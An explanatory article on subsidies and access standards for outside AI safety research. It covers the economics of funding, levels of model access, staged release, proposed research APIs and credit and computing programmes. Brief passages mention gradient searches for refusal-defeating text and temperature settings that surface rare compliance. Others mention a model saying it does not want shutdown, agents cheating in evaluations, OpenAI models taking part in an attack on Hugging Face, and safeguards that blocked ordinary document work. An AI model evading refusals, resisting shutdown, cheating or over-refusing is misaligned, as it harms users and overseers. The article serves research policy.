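# Subsidies for outside AI safety research and standards for access to AI models

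## Why outside safety research needs money and model access

Outside AI safety research is the study of an AI model's risks by people who do not work for the company that developed it. Most of it now concerns generative AI, models that produce text, images or computer code on request. A few companies build the most capable ("frontier") models and mostly keep them on their own servers, where outsiders use them through a chat window or a programming interface.

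Researchers elsewhere therefore depend on other people for money and access. The money pays for salaries and computing time for experiments. Access means permission and the technical means to examine a model closely enough to answer their question. A subsidy in this field is money, computing time, or free or cheap model use that someone provides to support research that nobody would otherwise pay for. An access standard sets out how much of a model a given kind of outsider should be able to see and change.

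### Who does the work, and what developers' own tests leave open

University laboratories and nonprofits do much of this research. The nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which looks for ways to keep an untrustworthy system under control. METR is also a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or assesses the developer's safety practices. Governments also have institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some researchers work alone. Philanthropy can pay on a large scale. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant backed by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

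*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring them and intervening once they are in use. For example, a researcher might ask whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or how months of conversation with it affect a lonely user.

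Developers study many of the same questions as outside researchers, and they know their own models better than anyone. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers' answers are not enough. A company's staff cannot anticipate every way people outside it will use or abuse a model, and a close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts. The company also wants to release the model, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Several of these writers work for organisations that would carry out the audits they recommend, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their best evidence does not depend on that interest, because it comes from the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems before some releases that the developers then fixed.

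Outsiders can find flaws in a developer's arguments as well as in its models. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, issued a risk report with a section on the danger of its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially while people still do part of it.

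Limited access to company data may also affect which topics outside researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing and alignment (training a model to behave as intended). Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters of actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to academics' lack of access to the logs of real conversations and the safety incident reports that companies hold. The count has limits because an AI model did much of the sorting and unpublished company research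 is missing.

### Why no single payer covers the cost

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published safety finding is close to a pure public good. Once a university team describes a flaw that several models share, every developer can repair it, including those that paid nothing for the research.

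In a hypothetical example, a study costs $200,000. Its result is worth $50,000 to each of four AI companies, which avoid some repairs and embarrassment, and $1 million to the public, which avoids the harm. The total benefit is $1.2 million, six times the study's cost.

| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Benefit to each payer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $200,000 | $50,000 | It loses $150,000 |
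| All four companies, equally | $50,000 | $50,000 | They break even |
| Three companies, while the fourth stays out | $66,667 | $50,000 | Each of the three loses $16,667; the fourth gains $50,000 |
| A public funder | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | The public gains $800,000 |

No company will pay for the study alone. If all four split the bill, they would only break even before legal fees, and each would do better by letting the other three pay. The companies therefore won't fund the study, even though it is worth $1.2 million. A government or foundation that cares about the public's share of the benefit can pay the whole bill, and the benefit will still far exceed the cost. But nobody can observe the public's $1 million share in advance, and a funder who estimates it badly will pay for the wrong studies.

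The literature on AI firms broadly supports this argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the developer's costs do not include those harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the costs of research come early and all at once, while competitors share in the benefits. It therefore expects too little exploratory safety research and calls public grants "essential". It makes an exception for small improvements to established methods, which companies readily fund because they improve the product.

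Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a related result with a formal model in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms and negotiates a fee with each. The provider's spending on safety benefits all of those firms, but the fees return only part of that benefit, so the provider may spend too little. Because the firms compete with one another, they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so underinvestment need not occur at every company in the chain. The analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

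### Two objections to subsidies

Public money may replace private money. If one of the four companies in the example valued the study at $250,000, it would have paid for the study anyway, and a $200,000 grant would only increase its profits. Economists have looked for this effect in research spending generally, and for a long time they disagreed. David, Hall and Toole surveyed 35 years of statistical studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999) and called the findings "ambivalent".

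Later evidence is more favourable to subsidies. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research there. They studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual French firms, and used predicted changes in defence spending to estimate the causal effect. Defence contracts differ from grants to a university group that tests a company's chatbot, so the finding is at most a reason not to assume that public money replaces private funding. The risk of replacement looks greatest where an outsider repeats a test that the developer would have run anyway, and smallest for questions that developers avoid.

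The other objection, more specific to AI, is that safety research may also make models more capable, or more useful to people who would misuse them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, counts as safety research and is also central to today's commercial systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that techniques for precisely controlling a model's behaviour might serve a malicious controller equally well. It treats the size of that danger as an empirical question and recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of it.

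Publishing safety research can do harm if it shows competitors what to work on. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a game in which a warning prompts defensive action, which lowers the chance of an accident, but may also prompt a rival to speed up its research, which raises it. A moderate reward for reporting reduces accident risk when the party giving the warning has little to lose from an accident, because it would otherwise warn too seldom. When that party already has a large stake, the best reward is zero. If the incentive to report rises above its best level, the rival's faster research reduces safety more than the additional warnings improve it, and above twice that level, warnings increase the risk on balance. These results come from assumptions, not data, and an outside researcher has no product of their own to protect. Still, funders have a reason to consider what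 a project would disclose, and to whom, before they pay for it.

If the study in the worked example also carried $1.1 million of expected harm from faster or more dangerous AI development, its net value would fall from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $100,000. The argument for subsidies therefore applies only to some kinds of research, and a proposal labeled "safety" may not be one of them.

### Levels of access

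What researchers can learn about a language model depends on which parts of it they can access. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. They stay fixed between inputs, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes for each input. *Gradients* measure how much the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

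A model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. *Log-probabilities* are the logarithms of these probabilities. The natural logarithm of 50% is about −0.69, and that of 1% is about −4.6.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary used in much of the later debate.

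| Level | What the researcher gets | Something it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as log-probabilities, a few activations, or fine-tuning on one's own data | Read how close the model came to answering a request that it refused |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to fine-tune | Use gradients to search for a string of text that defeats the model's refusals |
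| Outside-the-box | Information on how the developer built and deployed the model: training data, documents, internal test results | Search the training data for the test questions, in case a high score reflects memory |

The second row matters because black-box testing can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of complying with a dangerous request. A black-box tester who asks twenty times has a 54% chance of seeing only refusals, and may well report that the safeguard works. A tester who can read the log-probabilities may see on the first attempt that the model had a real chance of starting to comply. The difference matters when a model has a million users, because even a rare failure can then happen many times.

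Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other three, and a researcher can have it along with any of them. The boundaries between the other three are blurred. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning near the white-box end, while Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, put safety tests before and after fine-tuning in a "light-grey" zone. Many arrangements also rely on structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and researchers work through a controlled interface that permits certain operations. If the interface lets researchers run any analysis but not copy the weights, Casper and colleagues call the access "de facto white-box".

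Black-box tests have weaknesses that asking more questions will not fix. The tester cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, and predicts that wider access will reduce false negatives, which are tests that wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 compared what testers can find at different levels of access.

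Not every project needs the weights. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, ties the level of access to the research question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to establish unlawful discrimination, as in the loan example, but estimating what a malicious actor could do with an advanced model may require much more access.

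### Studying a model and using one

Researchers may want to use a frontier model as a tool as well as study it. They may have it write code, read a thousand papers or run experiments overnight, and those experiments may be on a different model.

Studying a model and using it as an assistant require different kinds of access. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argued that people who study models benefit most from fine-tuning, a view of the internals, and the ability to write the opening words of the model's answer. People who use a model as an assistant mostly don't need these. They want extensive use of the most capable version, with few needless refusals. An announcement that a group has "access" may not specify which kind. METR stated that, for a pre-release evaluation, OpenAI had given it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and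 the post's author replied that this might mean permission to study the model or permission to work with it.

The post is mainly about using the models. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that closing this gap might help outside groups more than multiplying their staff by ten. This forecast depends on AI progress continuing to accelerate. The practical complaint behind it is easier to check. In mid-2026, a researcher at Forethought, a research group outside the AI companies, reported that safeguards on Anthropic's public Fable model often blocked document review and strategy work.

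### Money without access, and access without money

Grants cannot pay for model access that developers do not offer. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers offered about $1,000, sometimes more, in API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through the developer's programming interface. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a 2024 post that compared the companies, Anthropic had by then given only one outside researcher fine-tuning or other deep access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that the company's standard usage policies still applied to the credits, so they gave researchers no wider permission. *Model access for third-parties* reported that by late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public "at any price".

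The reverse problem, having access to a model but not the computing power to use it, is clearest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A student can have complete white-box access to such a model but no machine large enough to run it. Thinking Machines, which had recently released two open-weight models, addressed this need in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) by offering safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service.

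If open-weight models could replace closed ones in safety research, funders could largely solve the access problem with money. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the disagreement over whether they can. One view is that dangers such as deception appear only in frontier models, and some safety techniques work only at that scale, so research far behind the frontier has limited value. The opposing view is that researchers can continue to make significant advances with less capable models. If the first view is right, outside research is limited more by access to closed models than by computing time, and the reverse is true if the second is right. The dispute hardly matters for research on what happens to real users, because that research needs conversation logs, which stay with the company whether or not it publishes the weights.

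## 2019–2023: staged release, structured access and the first study of what researchers need

Before 2019, outside researchers seldom had to ask for access to a language model, because developers usually published their models. OpenAI departed from this practice on February 14, 2019, when its *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing concern about malicious use, and gave researchers a much smaller one.

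### GPT-2 and staged release

Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Packt Hub quoted two machine-learning researchers, Anima Anandkumar and Mark Riedl, who objected that nobody could reproduce the work without the model.

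In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to what it called a "staged release". It would publish progressively larger versions and look for harm between releases. The February version had 124 million parameters (weights), about 8% of the full model's total. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

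Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's reasons for staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could use its experience with a small version to help decide about the next one, and the delay would give other people time to prepare. During the delay, four research groups could study the unreleased versions under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface that returned samples of text, or both. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output after fine-tuning.

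At least one of these projects affected the release. Cornell's readers gave the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. Middlebury showed that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four different ideologies, which was a reason not to publish it. The Middlebury and Texas projects both required training the model further, so neither could have been done through an interface that only returned samples.

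By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak support for staged release, since the company admitted that it could not observe every threat, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had published everything in February. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, as OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August.

The extensive negotiation needed for just four partnerships was the larger difficulty for outside researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was "no standardizable model sharing approach". Negotiating separate agreements would not work for hundreds of groups, every additional partner raised the risk of a leak, and private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power. They suggested vetting participants once and giving them several models on the same terms, as some geneticists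 do with genomic data.

OpenAI had also chosen the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that auditors in such an arrangement may seem to risk their early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access.

### Structured access

Staged release ends in publication, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate had focused too much on AI software as information that a developer either shares or withholds, when it is also a tool that people can use without having a copy. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction that prevents both harmful use and attempts to escape the controls by modifying or copying the system.

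His main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and let people send it text through an API. Shevlane explained in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI could therefore forbid a use such as targeted political advertising, watch for violations and cut off the offender. People often recognise a technology's harms too late to undo them, but a developer that still holds the model can withdraw it or narrow what it does.

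Researchers had already used the GPT-3 interface to study the model's truthfulness and biases, and OpenAI later let users fine-tune it. Shevlane wanted developers to go further. They could offer checkpoints, which are saved versions from earlier in training, so that outsiders could see when a behaviour first appeared. They could also give researchers logins with deeper access than customers have, or run a researcher's code on the model's internals and send back only the results, which depends partly on privacy-preserving tools. He left open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker can steal the model.

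Structured access also leaves the developer in control of who can use a model, so a company could cut off critics by the same means it uses to cut off spammers. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could decide which applications to permit, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, proposed that the planned US National AI Research Resource give researchers structured access to models as well as data and computing power.

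### A scale from closed to open

By 2023 developers had tried many ways of releasing models that fell between secrecy and full publication. Solaiman (2023) ordered them from most closed to most open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She was the first author of the GPT-2 report and by then worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
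| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | One version after another | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Automated queries, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

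The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit it and the less control the developer has over its misuse. In a non-exhaustive list of systems, Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models, increasingly so after GPT-2. A developer cannot always choose how open its system is. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image model Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

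The scale classifies releases but does not show which operations a researcher can perform. GPT-3 was at the API level both before and after OpenAI allowed fine-tuning, even though a researcher studying how training changes behaviour would need fine-tuning. Solaiman acknowledged that her framework did not capture every component. She separately listed materials that help outsiders assess risk, such as training data and the developer's test results, but did not work out which of them each kind of study requires.

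### Nineteen forms of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023) addressed that question in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They first divided access to a language model into 19 forms under five headings.

| Category | Forms of access |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompts; probabilities of the next piece of text; choice of the method that picks it |
| Fine-tuning | Training on example answers; training towards a goal the researcher defines; reinforcement learning |
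| Inspecting | Weights; activations; gradients; the information passed between layers; the researcher's own calculations on any of these |
| Modifying | Weights; activations; the information passed between layers; the researcher's own changes while the model runs |
| Further information | Training data; checkpoints; families of related models; facts about design and training |

This is finer than the division into black-, grey- and white-box access, and some of the distinctions matter for security. For instance, modifying a model doesn't always require inspecting it. A researcher can switch off one part of a model and watch how its answers change without seeing the numbers inside that part.

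Next they examined which forms of access earlier research had used. In April 2023 they collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, then added papers that cited them. Filtering left 66 papers: 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings), 19 on alignment, 15 on evaluation and 7 on robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs).

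| Who wrote the paper | Model built in-house | API | Open-source model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI organisations | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities with private organisations | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Private organisations mostly studied their own models, and academics mostly studied open ones. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations. No alignment paper used an API at all, and almost three-quarters of them involved fine-tuning.

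The search behind these counts began with the publications of five private organisations, so it was bound to find many papers on in-house models. More seriously, the counts cover only published papers, so they leave out the projects that matter most for access policy, those that researchers abandoned for lack of access.

### What the interviews added

Bucknall interviewed 12 AI researchers about such projects, mostly for about half an hour each. Five were senior, five were doctoral students and two were junior researchers without a doctorate. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Eight had their main post at a university, though two were on sabbatical at companies, and four worked for private AI firms. A sample this small can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

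Seven of the eight academics said that access often determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which was impossible without being able to fine-tune it. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One example was variable binding, such as keeping track of what X means after a user says that it stands for sunflowers. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in those models.

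Eight interviewees complained that developers gave too little information about their models. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who had correctly described a model's odd behaviour and explained it as a result of reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not trained that model in this way. The explanation was therefore wrong, and the author could not find out the real cause.

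Researchers' needs varied widely by field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sampling if they could automate it and afford it (free credits helped). Some also needed fine-tuning, because certain abilities appear only afterwards. Alignment researchers relied heavily on fine-tuning and on comparisons between related models. For robustness research, the study pointed to a need for output probabilities, fine-tuning and gradients, but this finding is based on seven papers, since none of the interviewees worked mainly in that field. Interpretability researchers wanted the most access, and one said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything".

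### The proposed research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with more functions than the commercial one, at least for sufficiently trusted researchers working on relevant projects.

**Control over sampling.** Researchers could choose how the model turns probabilities into text. The best-known setting is temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of starting its answer with a refusal and a 3% chance of starting to comply. At temperature 1 it complies 3% of the time, and at temperature 2 about 15%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely option, so a tester would never see the model comply. Varying the temperature therefore shows an evaluator more of what the model might do.

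**Log-probabilities** reveal near misses and let researchers compute perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability that the model gives to each next word in the text. If a model gives each of these words a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

For fine-tuning, the study's minimum was to let researchers train a model on their own examples, with more flexible methods for trusted people who could show a need. Researchers could then test whether brief training removes a safeguard or brings out a hidden ability. Developers would also have to explain their fine-tuning procedure. Interviewees suspected that OpenAI's service adjusted only a small part of the model, which would make comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning misleading.

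**Stable versions.** Old models would stay available after new ones came out, so that other researchers could repeat an experiment or compare generations. One interviewee described the complaint that a model could change without notice halfway through an analysis.

Under Bucknall and Trager's proposal, researchers would learn which model they were using, its relative size, how the developer had fine-tuned it and what data it was trained on, including whether that data contained their test questions. A family of models that differ only in size, or only in fine-tuning, lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to that one difference. Some of this information would help competitors, so Bucknall and Trager would give it only to the most trusted researchers, on condition that they keep it confidential. That could prevent those researchers from publishing results that depend on it.

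Bucknall and Trager's proposal left out access to model internals because they considered weights and activations too sensitive and the methods for studying them too immature. They noted that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. Most interpretability work at the time used small models anyway, so the omission did little harm in 2023. But it meant that a research API would help least with the kind of research in the largest group of papers in their sample.

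### Whether "minimal sufficient access" can be set in advance

The proposal's basic principle is that each researcher should get the least access sufficient for the work. A developer can easily apply this to a simple project. For example, a researcher who wants to count how often a model gives dangerous medical advice needs automated sampling from a version that will not change.

The minimum access a project needs is harder to set in advance when one result determines the next question. An interviewee gave the example of a model that generates text saying it does not want people to shut it down. A researcher can discover this by sampling, but needs information about the fine-tuning data to interpret it. If the data contained such statements, the model may only be repeating them. If not, the tendency came from something else, which is more worrying. The researcher would also need fine-tuning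 access to test whether more training removes the tendency, and access to activations to look for its mechanism. If the developer had granted only the minimum access for the original proposal, the researcher could not have done any of this follow-up work.

In their summary of needs, Bucknall and Trager count a form of access as essential to a field if at least some valuable and practical projects require it, so their list for alignment combines the needs of many studies. Most alignment researchers need less than the whole list, but some good projects would be impossible if developers gave only the access that all the researchers need. The lists also go out of date. Interviewees expected that sampling would not be enough to evaluate future models.

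A developer can set only a minimum level of access in advance, such as stable versions and basic documentation, along with a procedure for requesting more. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh each project's benefits and risks. The board would have to hear further requests as a study progressed. To keep "minimal" access from growing to whatever researchers ask for, it could require them to show the result that makes the next step necessary. The difficulty of defining access remained in January 2026, when *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "appropriate" access without specifying what that meant.

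### What developers offer in 2026

In August 2023, Bucknall and Trager catalogued the access that AI companies offered to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let API users adjust sampling. Only OpenAI showed log-probabilities, for the five most likely next tokens, and only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as standard, on its older GPT-3 models. None of the three gave access to model internals, training data or checkpoints from the original training.

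OpenAI first expanded access to fine-tuning and then began to withdraw it. It opened reinforcement fine-tuning, which none of the three had offered in 2023, to verified organisations on its o4-mini model, according to Chris McKay of the technology site Maginative. Its documentation also describes access to checkpoints, but only from a customer's own fine-tuning run. OpenAI is now ending the self-serve service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new models on January 6, 2027. Tessl, a software company, noted in 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.

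Anthropic has reduced users' control over sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted either temperature or a similar setting, top_p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, lists the removal of these settings among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic now tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave them out, and the API rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Researchers can still sample Fable 5.2 as often as they can pay for, but they can no longer run the temperature experiment described above on it.

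OpenAI provides dated versions of its models and normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was available until October 23, 2026, long enough for most studies. OpenAI is due to retire the first GPT-5, dated August 2025, on December 11, 2026. Those 16 months are short for a doctoral student who needs to repeat an experiment for reviewers. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a retired model. In September 2026 it shut down babbage-002 and davinci-002, two models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This removed one way for outsiders to study what that training changes.

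## 2020–2026: credits, computing time and grants for outside researchers

Experiments on AI models cost money even when a developer lets outsiders sample or fine-tune its models. Companies have given researchers credits for their models, and governments have offered time on large computers. Companies, governments and foundations have also made grants, which can cover salaries as well. The headline sums range from $1,000 to $2.6 billion. They are hard to compare because some are unmet budget requests, others are companies' promises of their own products, and only a few are money that researchers have received.

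### Credits from AI companies

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its publicly available models. It reopened the programme in February 2025 and particularly invites early-career researchers with little money in countries its API serves. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, adding the credits then takes four to six weeks, so someone who applies just after a review may wait four months. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI does not extend or renew them.

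OpenAI has published two lists of research topics it wants to support. Both include alignment, fairness, misuse and effects on society. The list on the application page adds economics and interface design but omits robustness and interpretability, which are on the other list. Omitting interpretability may make little practical difference, since credits for a public model do not let researchers examine its internals.

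Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar offer for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Anthropic makes decisions once a month and awards more than $1,000 only in rare cases. It receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. It does not state how many applications it approves.

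The credits do not cover fine-tuning or unreleased models. They are also awkward for researchers who study how to break a model's safeguards, because their experiments look like the abuse that Anthropic's usage policy forbids. Anthropic suggests that researchers who already work closely with one of its employees ask that person to seek an exemption, and that others apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws.

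Microsoft's broader programme, Accelerate Foundation Models Research, gave academics access to models on its Azure cloud. An open call drew close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries, according to Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*. One of the programme's aims was to align AI with human goals, but the pilot projects that Microsoft described were a chatbot for teaching English writing, summaries of radiology reports, a traffic monitor and a tool for querying astronomy papers. *AI labs can boost external safety research* listed what each company had done for outside safety researchers and put "Nothing" beside Microsoft's name. Its author either missed the programme or did not count it as safety support, which is plausible given the pilot projects.

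The largest company commitment raises the same question of what counts. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. That equals 50,000 of the standard $1,000 awards. OpenAI did not say how much of the total was cash and how much was its own products. Its examples were mostly about science and teaching, such as diagnosing rare diseases and transcribing old books at Oxford's Bodleian Library. The example closest to safety research was work at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital on aligning AI with human values in medical decisions.

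### What $1,000 buys

In 2022, $1,000 could pay for a good deal of research on a leading model. Anderljung and colleagues estimated the cost of a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The study probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write) and received answers of similar length, for a total of at most 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that would cost about $24, so $1,000 would have covered 41 such studies.

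Much current safety research concerns agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Agents cost far more to test because at each step the model normally processes everything that has happened so far. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second, and *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total over *n* steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed.

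In a run of 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model, the model reads 20.1 million tokens in total and writes 100,000. This example assumes that the developer charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and gives a 90% discount on text it has stored from an earlier step. Actual prices differ between models, but the calculation works the same way.

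| | No discount on stored text | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $100.50 | $10.95 |
| Writing | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| **One run** | $103.00 | $13.45 |
| Complete runs for $1,000 | 9 | 74 |
| Evaluation with 100 tasks, five runs each | $51,500 | $6,725 |

Even at the lower price, the standard award pays for about 15% of this evaluation. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss with so few runs. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a researcher who can afford 74 runs has a 48% chance of never seeing it. The calculation includes only the cost of running the model, not the weeks spent building the tasks and reading the transcripts.

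In 2026, METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models had taken part, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one of the attacking models. The credits were worth as much as 400 of the standard awards, though an incident investigation is a poor guide to the cost of a routine test.

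### Public computing in the United States

The American government's main response to the cost of AI research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing time, data and software. In January 2023, a task force that Congress ordered in 2020 reported that NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over six years, far more than it has received, and suggested starting with a pilot if the full sum was not available. According to Time, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched that pilot in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had advised the task force, said that the pilot was not enough and that Congress needed to pass a law and provide the funds.

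The companies mostly promised their own products. The two contributions with the highest stated value in NSF's published list are $30 million from Nvidia, largely computing on its own cloud, and $20 million in Azure credits from Microsoft. Together they equal about 2% of the task force's request. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude to 10 researchers working on climate change.

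The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that NSF was making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. The award pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support, while agencies, universities and companies still provide the computers. The $35 million is therefore not comparable to the $2.6 billion, most of which has no visible replacement.

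According to Bruch, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy is one of NAIRR's four goals, but neither figure separates safety research from the use of AI in fields such as medicine or materials science. NSF also plans to connect the operations centre with three of its other programmes, one for regional computing hubs and two for scientific data, but none is specifically for safety research.

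California has done less. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. According to the text of the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, a 14-member consortium has until January 1, 2027, to report on what the cluster would cost, who might pay and which projects should be able to use it. This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. In May 2026, California Compute's *Primary Documents* recorded that the legislature had not done so.

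The state then left CalCompute out of its budget. An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency formed a consortium with the agency's approval and plans to deliver a report by January 1, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). A group asked for donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report that the law requires, according to *CalCompute framework report research funding*.

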